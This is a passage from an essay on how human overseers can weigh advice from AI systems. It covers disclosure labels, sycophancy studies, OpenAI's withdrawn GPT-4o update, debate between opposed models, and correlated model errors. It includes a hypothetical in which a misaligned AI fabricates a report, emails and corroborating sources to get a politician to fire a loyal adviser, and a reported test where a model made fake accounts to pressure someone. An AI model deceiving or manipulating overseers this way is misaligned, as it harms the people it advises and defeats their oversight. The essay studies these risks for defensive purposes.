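The researchers used only true statements and real photographs, and chose different ones for Democrats and Republicans. A rival adviser, or anyone else who wanted an overseer to ignore good advice, could do the same. In many organisations, a warning about an adviser's motives comes from an interested party, so the overseer has as much reason to discount it as to discount the advice.

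### Teaching people how models work

Disclosures and warnings have to reach people before each conversation, but training might protect them more generally. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people act as a language model in training. They predict the next word in a text, imitate example answers, and pick the response that human raters would prefer. Some exercises show how a model can use emotional appeals or tailor a message to its listener.

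The researchers compared people who took the tutorial with people who watched a video about the history of AI. All 274 participants then talked to a persuasive chatbot based on GPT-4o. It either asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without giving any cause, or steered people towards certain hotels on a booking site. The participants knew no real money was involved.

The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Odds can make an effect sound larger than it is. If half of the untrained people had been persuaded, this reduction would mean that about 37% of the trained people were. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 65%. Nobody tested whether the effect lasted beyond the session.

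It is also unclear why the tutorial worked. It raised people's scores on a questionnaire about knowledge of AI, but those scores did not predict who resisted the chatbot. Trust in AI did not predict this either, and it fell by similar amounts in both groups. Playing the part of a model may have made people more alert to persuasion in a way the questionnaire did not measure.

In all three situations, including the appeal for a real charity, the trained participants were less likely to be persuaded. Fan and colleagues accept that the tutorial may make people more resistant to all persuasion, whether honest or manipulative. They also see signs that trained people had become more discerning. Among those who agreed to pay, trained people gave more to the charity than untrained people did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). This evidence is weak because some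 of the averages come from few people. Only 11 of the 34 untrained people who met the chatbot with no cause agreed to pay it anything.

### Scepticism without information about accuracy

The statement of aim, the warnings of party bias and the tutorial all reduced persuasion, but none of these experiments showed that people became better at telling good advice from bad. An automated check rated 95.7% of the claims in the British experiment as accurate, so people who resisted that chatbot were mostly resisting true claims. They could still have been right to resist, because a persuader can choose true facts selectively. But the same resistance would also have made them learn less from an adviser who chose facts fairly.

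The quiz with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives a rough idea of how much disclosure could reduce the benefit of good advice. Suppose a disclosure had halved the effects of both honest and misleading persuasion there. An adviser who was honest on 80% of questions would then have raised accuracy by 3.4 points instead of 6.7. One who was honest on only 20% would have lowered it by 4.8 points instead of 9.6. An adviser would still have had to be honest on about 55% of questions to break even. Under this assumption, disclosure halves both the harm from a bad adviser and the help from a good one, and the overseer still has to find out which kind they have.

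A disclosure can also reveal only what its writer knows. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could state the chatbot's aim because they had given it that aim. A company that deploys a model could likewise publish the instructions it gives the model, along with commercial interests such as a fee for recommending a particular hotel. But a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might have an aim that appears in none of its instructions, so the overseer could read all of them without learning what that aim is.

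Human experts present a milder form of this problem. Cain and Banker argue that most biased doctors sincerely believe their own advice, so they can disclose who pays them but not how far the money has affected their judgement. An incomplete disclosure may even do harm. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out that listeners sometimes take disclosure as a sign of honesty and trust the adviser more. A manager who has read a model's harmless instructions might become less wary of its advice for the same reason.

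If nobody knows what a model is trying to achieve, including the people who built it, the only accurate warning is that it may be biased in some unknown way. This is close to the general warning that had no measurable effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, so disclosure is likely to help overseers least in such cases.

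## Recognising flattery from people and from chatbots

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm or flatter the user when this is not warranted, ought to be an easier problem than an unknown aim, which nobody can disclose. Researchers know that chatbots are sycophantic and can explain it in one sentence. The overseer must still recognise the flattery, which Plutarch thought self-love made difficult, since people already half believe what a flatterer tells them.

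### Flattery of chief executives

Chief executives get plenty of practice at dealing with flattery. *Set Up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) used surveys to measure how much managers and directors complimented 451 chief executives of American companies and went along with their opinions. Those who received more flattery and agreement were more overconfident about their strategic judgement and leadership. They were also less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly.

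The researchers could not assign flattery at random, so some of this link may exist because vain and stubborn chief executives attract more flatterers or promote them. Surveys may also miss flattery that neither side would call by that name. But if experience protected people well against flattery, the most flattered chief executives should have been the best at discounting praise, and they don't seem to have been.

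Recognising flattery may not be enough to resist it. Chan and Sengupta (2010), in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*, had people read a shop's message that praised their taste in clothes and invited them to buy some. The shop knew nothing about them and obviously wanted their money. When people had time to reflect, they took this into account and rated the shop lower. Their quick, unreflective judgements stayed more favourable and had more influence on their later behaviour. An overseer could therefore sincerely call an adviser a flatterer and still lean towards its proposal.

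### Chatbots that take the user's side

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) cites older research which found that flattery from a computer has effects similar to flattery from a person. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models flatter people and how the flattery affects them. The first preprint, from October 2025, included two experiments on people, and the version *Science* published in March 2026 included three.

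The researchers gave 11 models a total of 11,587 prompts. On average, the models affirmed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Another set of prompts described harmful actions, such as lying about when the user had sent some documents, and the models endorsed 47% of these actions.

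The three experiments involved 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own past over eight turns with a version of the chatbot that either approved of their behaviour or did not. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

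| Effect of flattery, compared with disapproval | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated author varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 points | +1.53 points | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 points | −1.03 points | −0.49 points |

Effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they started with firmer views than they had about an imagined dispute. Flattery also made people less likely to apologise or admit fault in messages to the other person in the conflict. The share who did so was 50% among those whose adviser had taken their side, compared with 75% among those whose adviser had disapproved.

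It is harder to say how many people the chatbot misled. The forum had already found the person at fault in the imagined disputes, but nobody had heard the other side in the live chats, so some people who became more convinced that they were right may have been right.

People rated the flattering adviser's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. So a person who judged advisers by how useful a conversation felt would tend to choose the flattering one.

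Two of the clues that an overseer might use to spot flattery, a reply's tone and its stated author, did not help. Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a warm, human-like style and others in a neutral, machine-like one, and flattery distorted people's judgement just as much in either style. Someone who listens for gushing language would miss a model that calmly explains why the user was justified, much as Plutarch's readers might have missed the flatterer who seemed sober and busy. The researchers also told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less and rated its advice lower when they were told it came from an AI, but its flattery influenced them just as much.

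An overseer who dismissed whichever adviser seemed biased would tend to keep the one that flattered them. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who found their adviser more objective were more strongly affected. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* covers three experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues, in which people saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as biased.

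### When the advice is still worth having

A flattering adviser can still be useful. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports experiments with about 1,500 people in which AI advice, on average, moved them away from their first leanings. Their choices became more alike, and more accurate on questions that had a right answer. When the researchers made the model more sycophantic, people's choices converged less. Flattery made the advice less useful, but the information in it usually had a larger effect.

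These results probably look so much better than those of Cheng and colleagues because the questions were of a different kind. Someone who asks which of two answers is correct has little pride at stake, and the model knows things they don't, whereas someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly is asking about themselves and has told the model only their own side. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* itself allows that flattery could do more harm where people's identity is involved. A manager who asks a chatbot to compare two suppliers is closer to the first situation, but is closer to the second when asking about a reorganisation they designed and announced.

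Chatbots also seem to flatter by default. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four versions of one model. One had instructions to be accurate and hold its position under pressure, another to affirm the user before gently raising any concern, and a third never to contradict the user. The fourth, which had no special instructions, frequently agreed with users and validated them. In one test, users' saying they liked a piece of work affected its feedback more than it affected feedback from the versions instructed to flatter.

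Participants discussed opinions with these versions of the model and had them comment on draft emails. They rated the accurate version lower than the others, and extra flattery did not make the model more popular than it was without instructions. This is a little reassuring about commercial pressure, because a company would gain nothing in ratings by making an already agreeable model more servile, though it would still lose approval by making the model candid. The accurate version was also told to skip unnecessary praise, so people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement, and the experiment could not separate the two. Participants also did not knowingly choose wrong answers, because the researchers measured accuracy and approval on different tasks.

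*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which covers five studies with 3,075 people, helps to explain why flattering chatbots appeal to people. Participants chose the flattering AI because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, rather than because they thought it gave better advice. An overseer who recognises this preference in themselves could keep a pleasant chatbot for company and consult a less pleasant one about budgets.

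### Warning people about flattery

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a label could protect people from sycophantic AI. In the study, 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. A control group saw no banner, and the other participants saw one of three banners above the chat throughout. The first stated only that the chatbot was an AI. The second added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being.

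The researchers reported the effects in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*).

| Banner, compared with none | Trust in the chatbot's integrity | Perceived objectivity | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | Under 0.08 either way | Under 0.08 either way | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Warning of flattery | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| Warning of flattery and its harms | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

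Both warnings about flattery lowered trust and made the chatbot seem less objective. Neither significantly changed how much people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. People also felt just as understood and cared for as they did without a warning.

The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the paper's title implies. The longer warning changed perceived objectivity and belief in being right by similar amounts (0.11 and 0.09 standard deviations), although only the change in objectivity was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for belief in being right runs from a reduction of 0.20 to an increase of 0.02, so the warning may have helped slightly.

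But it cannot have helped much. Cheng and colleagues' live chats used the same procedure, and their confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 points for belief in being right. The one-point gap between flattered people and the rest was therefore about 0.6 standard deviations. A reduction of 0.09 standard deviations would remove about a seventh of that gap, and 0.20 would remove about a third.

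Ibrahim and colleagues cite another 2026 study, of political discussions, in which warning labels did not stop flattery from making people overconfident.

### Why the warning is hard to apply

Warnings have worked much better against chatbots that argue. The statement of aim that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested roughly halved persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning with 3,208 Americans that someone can prompt a language model to persuade and that it may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's political attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In one of the two experiments, also telling some people which side the model would take made no detectable difference.

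That result is surprising, given that a general warning of bias had no measurable effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. The wording may matter, since their warning mentioned bias that remained despite efforts at balance, which sounds accidental, while Orchinik and Rand's described a motive and a tactic. Orchinik and Rand's warning also did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general, so its effect was almost the opposite of that of the flattery labels, which lowered trust in the chatbot but left its influence largely intact.

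The listener's own wishes probably explain much of this difference. In the political experiments, the model nearly always argued against what the person already thought. People who had read the warning wanted to resist anyway, and it gave them a reason. They also knew to doubt the statements they disagreed with. With flattery, listeners have to doubt the statements they find most convincing and would most like to be true. The label warned people that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong", but to use it they first had to suspect that they were wrong, and most had come to the chatbot to find out whether they were. A person can also accept that chatbots flatter their users and still think a particular compliment was deserved.

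Ibrahim and colleagues suggest something similar, since people tend to accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. They also propose that flattery works by making people feel understood, which the labels did not address. A warning might even make people rely on the system more, by giving them a false sense that they understand it.

There is another reason to expect little from a label, even if someone follows its warning perfectly. Suppose a manager is 90% sure that a plan is sound and shows it to an adviser. Candid and flattering advisers both approve 90% of sound plans, but a candid one approves 10% of unsound plans and a flattering one approves 51%. The 51% is the rate at which the models sided with people whom the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong.

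| | Manager's correct belief after approval | Manager's correct belief after criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Candid adviser | 99% | 50% |
| Flattering adviser | 94% | 65% |

A manager who mistakes the flatterer for a candid adviser will be 99% sure of a plan after hearing approval, and one who heeds the warning will be 94% sure. Both will go ahead, because the warning can only remove the extra confidence that the praise added, and the manager was confident from the start. The missing criticism is the larger loss, and the warning cannot replace it. A candid adviser would have objected to nine unsound plans in ten, and each objection would have lowered the manager's confidence to 50%. The flatterer objects to about half of them.

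This may partly explain why the labels did so little. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval because people tended to take replies meant to be neutral as support. The gap they measured therefore includes both the effect of praise on one group and the effect of criticism on the other, and a label can only counter the effect of praise. The table also shows that criticism from a flattering adviser is still quite valuable, so an overseer should not ignore such an adviser altogether.

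In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) took the argument further by simulating users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Over a long conversation, a flattering chatbot can still lead these users to become very confident in something false. According to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*, neither factual guardrails nor warnings to the user solved the problem. A chatbot that states only true facts can still select the ones that suit the user's theory, like the furnace salesman with his accurate chart. The simulation cannot show how often this happens to real people, but it does show that it can happen without vanity or carelessness.

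### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, that as well as flattering users, the update had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before OpenAI released the update, the model did well on the company's standard evaluations. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results, and the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release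 measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable user results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

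The company had in effect sought a second opinion from the people being flattered. If users rate flattering replies 9% to 15% higher, as they did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a more sycophantic model will tend to look like an improvement in any test that measures approval, and a larger test would only make the result look more certain. The expert testers were better placed because their job was to judge the model and they had no personal stake in its answers. They sensed a problem that the test results did not show, but they could not say exactly what it was, which made their concern easy to overrule.

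OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality and reliability, could now block a launch even when the A/B results were good. It promised to give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing, add evaluations for sycophancy, and let some users volunteer to try new versions early. It also promised to announce even small updates. It had released this one with little explanation because it expected the change to be subtle. These commitments would make it easier for testers to win a similar argument, although outsiders cannot easily check how OpenAI weighs them when a release is due.

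The public caught the problem within days. Many people saw it in screenshots of the chatbot praising someone else's bad idea, which may have made the flattery easier to recognise. The flattery was also extreme, and a subtler version might have passed the same checks and stayed in use.

An individual overseer can use both of these advantages. A colleague with no stake in a plan can read the conversation and may see flattery that the plan's author cannot. The overseer can also adapt Plutarch's trick of pretending to change one's mind to see whether the companion follows, by describing a dispute to a chatbot from one side and then, in a new conversation, from the other. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* included a similar check, and the version that was never to contradict anyone was more likely than the gentler flatterer to endorse both sides of a moral conflict. If a chatbot tells both parties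 that they are right, its support is not evidence for either side. The overseer should use a chat with no memory of earlier ones, since a model that can detect which side the user is really on may pass the test and still flatter.

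## Seeking a second opinion when the advisers are models

An overseer can get a second opinion on a chatbot's praise by showing it to a colleague. Putting the same question to another model takes about a minute and follows Machiavelli's advice to consult several counsellors. How much this protects the overseer depends on the second model's goals and on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

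### Why a rival helps

In a 1986 paper, Milgrom and Roberts showed how a suspicious listener can draw conclusions from what a single party leaves out of its case. They also considered a listener who believes every claim and never wonders what is missing. Competition between advisers can still lead this listener to the right decision if the advisers cannot lie and if, whenever the listener is heading for a wrong decision, at least one informed adviser prefers the right one. That adviser then has a reason to reveal the missing fact.

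A customer who trusts a furnace salesman's chart may buy the wrong furnace, because the chart omits better ones. If a rival selling a better furnace is also in the room, she will show its certificate, which protects the customer even if he suspects nothing. This protection disappears if both sellers earn commission on the same furnace, if the rival does not know what the chart omits, or if anyone can forge a certificate.

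Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, studied advisers whose claims nobody can verify, as Crawford and Sobel had done for a single adviser. Both advisers in their model know the truth, and each wants to push the decision in its own preferred direction. Consulting both is always worthwhile if they lean in opposite directions, but never if they lean in the same direction. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that opposed advisers can reveal the whole truth in a longer debate where each may rebut the other.

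The department head who wants £100,000 too much shows why the direction of an adviser's bias matters. Her deputy, who also wants a bigger budget, has no reason to contradict her when she exaggerates, but a finance officer who wants to spend less than the director does has good reason to. However, Krishna and Morgan found that a cabinet of extremists is of no value. If the department head wanted £1 million and the finance officer wanted to spend nothing, whatever the need, the director would learn nothing from hearing both, because neither one's figures would depend on the need.

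Two copies of one model with the same instructions presumably have the same aims, like the department head and her deputy. A second copy may catch a careless mistake, but on this theory it would not protect against a bias that both copies share.

### What happened when people heard both sides

Researchers have tested opposed advisers as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than people do. In "debate", two advisers argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. The researchers compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right about half the time.

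*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges on difficult questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The advisers had read the stories and could show the judge short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. The advisers were mostly student debaters from New York University, and GPT-4 replaced them in a second set of sessions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions and genuine extracts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the adviser. For each argument, the model wrote 16 drafts, and the study used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Without an adviser, people got 60% of these questions right.

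These models are now obsolete, and the judges had no prior opinions about the stories. Later experiments used subjects on which people already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease with advice from GPT-4o. In the newest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked about little-known developments in science and technology. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject, and used Claude Opus 4.5 to write the arguments.

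| Experiment | Advisers | Judges right with one adviser | Judges right with two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% |

In four of the five comparisons, judges who heard two opposed advisers did 9 or 10 points better. The exception is the 2023 comparison with GPT-4, which lied so unconvincingly that an opponent had little to add. When GPT-4 was the only adviser and argued for the wrong answer, judges still got 87% of the questions right, whereas dishonest human advisers fooled judges 40% of the time.

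The mistakes that judges made fit the theory of rival advisers quite well. Michael and colleagues reviewed the sessions where a judge with one human adviser had chosen wrongly. In 52% of them, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest adviser. An opponent would have had a reason to produce it. Debates were also only 68% as long as the one-adviser sessions, so judges heard both sides without having to read more. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had overlooked useful evidence, and in a quarter the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

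In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when a lone adviser argued for a false one. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with one adviser, compared with 9% of debates. Sceptical judges gained less from having a second adviser, and their 4.7-point gain could be due to chance.

Khan and colleagues also found, though only in tests where another model was the judge, that selecting for more persuasive arguments made judges less accurate when they heard one adviser but more accurate when they heard a debate. The debaters' skill grew faster when they were defending the truth. If this held generally, an overseer could welcome very persuasive advisers as long as each was paired with an opponent.

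The benefit of debate may not hold without evidence that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues warn that without genuine extracts, a debater defending the wrong answer could simply invent a story that supported it. The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues had no such extracts, and its results are much weaker. People who read a debate went from 41.3% right to 57.6%, but they had started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the rise may be a return towards chance. The percentages imply about 92 judges in that group and 80 in the group with one adviser, too few to show that the 9-point gap between them is real. A larger pool of people who read debates was right 61.3% of the time, and the most confident quarter or so of their judgements were right 75% of the time. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss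 the debate with each other did not help.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style can change who wins a debate when both sides have the same facts. Each of 369 people read a debate about a detective story in which one model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Neither model was allowed to invent evidence. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use a rhetorical tactic, such as jargon, logical fallacies or length. This moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used the tactic (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The true effect of a typical tactic may be smaller, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges.

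Only 30% of the judges could tell afterwards which side had used a tactic. These judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Persuasion knowledge may have helped them resist the tactic, but they may also have been readier to see tricks in an argument they had just rejected, since the researchers asked about tactics after the verdict. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, but each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so two of the stories may have been harder. The reasons people gave for their verdicts are a more useful clue. Those who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive or opportunity.

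This may become even harder as models get stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues in which debate did best of four oversight games, but all four became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

In the model debates described above, the two advisers were usually copies of one model, and they disagreed because the researchers had told them to. Most people who consult a second chatbot just ask it the same question and see whether the answers match. A match is good evidence only if the second adviser would probably not have repeated a mistake made by the first.

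Suppose three advisers each answer 20% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of questions. On questions with several possible wrong answers, they may also make different mistakes, so all three will give the same wrong answer at most 0.8% of the time. Three copies of one model that always answer alike will give the same wrong answer 20% of the time, as often as a single copy is wrong.

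Different models fall somewhere between these extremes, and measuring where takes some care. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most yes-or-no questions even if their errors are independent, because both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured only the agreement beyond this:

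similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If the two models actually agreed on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, on a scale where independent models score 0 and identical ones score 1. The full measure also accounts for how likely each model was to give each answer. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. When the researchers had models grade other models' answers, the graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. An overseer who asks one model to check another's advice may therefore get approval that reflects a mistake both models make.

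In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across a leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies, and accuracy itself made a larger difference. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no announced connection between them. A customer who consulted both models would almost never have been warned by a disagreement when both were wrong.

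The same pattern appears in models from 2026. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they err on exactly the same questions. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges using the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation. The three models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges.

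We can apply the same correlation to the three advisers who are wrong on 20% of questions to see how strongly their agreement supports an answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows that the correlation between pairs does not determine how often all three are wrong together, so the middle row of the table gives a range.

| Three advisers, each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions | All wrong together | Chance they are right when all three agree |
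|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.8% | 98% |
| Errors correlated at 0.56 | 6% to 13% | 84% to 92% |
| Identical copies | 20% | 80% |

An overseer who treats three correlated models as independent will be 98% sure of their unanimous answers when the right figure may be 84%. Applying an old discount to a more persuasive adviser also makes an overseer too confident, but here the overseer is right about how reliable each model is.

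Asking the same chatbot again in a new window adds little as a second opinion, because a model's answers can vary between attempts but tend to share the same errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found that the errors of two answers from one model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Thirty answers from different models contained about as much information as 1.65 independent answers.

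A different brand of model does not guarantee a different view either. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a checker from another model family shared at least as many errors with the original judge as a checker from the same family did. Hossain and colleagues did find more independence when they combined leading models with weaker, freely available ones, since the two groups tended to err on different questions. But an adviser can be independent simply because it knows less, and the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

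An overseer who goes by majority vote will also often reject a correct answer that one of the models gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. It would be better to treat a dissenting answer as a reason to look the matter up, at least when the decision is worth the trouble.

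All these figures measure ordinary mistakes on tests with known answers. They do not measure how often two models would deliberately mislead someone in the same way, and that rate could be higher or lower.

### The politician's adviser

The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an overseer who gets every second opinion from the same adviser that gave the first. In its scenario, nobody has taken precautions, and an AI system far more capable than those of 2026 has a harmful aim, either its own or one planted by a foreign government. The system tells a busy politician that one of their longtime human advisers is secretly undermining them.

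The AI has earned the politician's trust. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Over the following month, other evidence against the adviser turns up. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been away a lot and leaves much of his work to his own AI. A think tank report fabricated by the politician's AI describes the adviser's foreign policy advice as consistently bad. The politician receives emails, some from real constituents and some synthetic, demanding action on an issue the adviser had said to ignore. When the politician asks the AI for evidence on the other side, it gives the weakest counterarguments available.

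The politician could fall for this without being gullible. If the AI has been right 99 times out of 100, believing its next claim is normally sensible, and the false claim looks like all the others. The post mentions six other sources that corroborate the lie, all of which trace back to the same AI. Suppose the politician starts out 5% sure that the adviser is disloyal, and each source is four times as likely to point to disloyalty if the adviser is disloyal as if the adviser is loyal. One source should raise that belief to 17%, and six independent sources would raise it to 99.5%. If all six repeat one AI's accusation, they should count as only one source, and a politician who counts them separately will dismiss a loyal adviser with almost no doubt.

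Invented support of this kind has appeared in testing. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that the model which targeted a software maintainer in its test also made fake accounts to apply pressure.

The post concedes that a rival AI, which the politician trusted just as much, might expose the lie, but the rival would have to want to do so and be in a position to. The author also doubts that the politician would respond well to two AIs contradicting each other. The politician might stop trusting both, pick a favourite, or put the disagreement down to the sort of error that AIs sometimes make.

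In the debate experiments, the researchers assigned each model a side, so the rival's preferences did not matter. An overseer can likewise ask another model to make the best case that the adviser is loyal. This works only if that model does its honest best when asked. The AI in the story plainly did not, and the politician made the mistake of asking it for the defence when it was also the accuser.

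A model from a different company is a better choice here than the figures on shared errors suggest. Two models can make the same mistakes about Colombian law because they learned from similar texts, but a foreign government that had secretly planted a loyalty in one company's model would have to do it again in the other's. If the harmful aim instead arose by accident from training methods that both companies use, the two models might be biased in the same direction, and by Krishna and Morgan's result a second one would be no help. The post also considers it possible that AIs with different goals would collude anyway, but it calls the question very complex and leaves it open. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends heavily on an untested assumption.

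The rival's limited access to information seems a more serious difficulty. In the experiments with science-fiction stories, both advisers had read the whole story. A rival AI that saw only the think tank's report could criticise its reasoning, but it would not know where the adviser had spent the previous week. To find out, it would need the adviser's calendar, the original emails and the data behind the report. Someone has to arrange this access before the adviser lies. The post recommends placing AIs with conflicting goals where they can check each other, and avoiding large memory stores that would let copies of one AI coordinate across a government.

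The accused adviser is already available as a well-informed rival. He knows where he was, and nobody has a stronger reason to reveal it, which is what Milgrom and Roberts require of a competing party. The post considers a victim of such a lie who comes to the politician's office to protest, and expects the politician to treat this as one argument against many. That would be natural for a politician who had counted six sources, but one who had asked where each of them came from would be weighing the accused adviser's account against a single accusation. The accused adviser is also an interested party, so his word alone should not settle the matter, but the politician can check the adviser's diary and letters.

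Against such advice, the post argues that checking takes time and that people who distrust very capable AIs will lose out to those who trust them. This is plausible for routine work, but few politicians dismiss longtime advisers so often that spending an afternoon checking each time would put them at a disadvantage. An AI could avoid being checked by telling many small lies over time, none important enough to justify that much checking.

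If a rival did speak up, the politician would still have to decide which AI to believe, like the judges in the experiments. In the best results, where the advisers had to quote from a text they could not alter, those judges were right 84% to 88% of the time. Judges of Claude Opus 4.5's debates had nothing comparable to rely on and were right about 60% of the time. The politician's chances of choosing correctly would therefore depend a good deal on finding records that neither AI had written or summarised.

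## Consultants and graders who checked a model's work

The politician in that scenario asked the accusing AI for evidence on the other side. Overseers often check an adviser by asking it to justify itself. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) did so with GPT-4 in 2023. In another experiment, graders judged a model's answers and programs after training had rewarded it for winning approval. Both groups had better reasons to look for mistakes than most survey participants in persuasion experiments.

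### Challenging GPT-4 on a business decision

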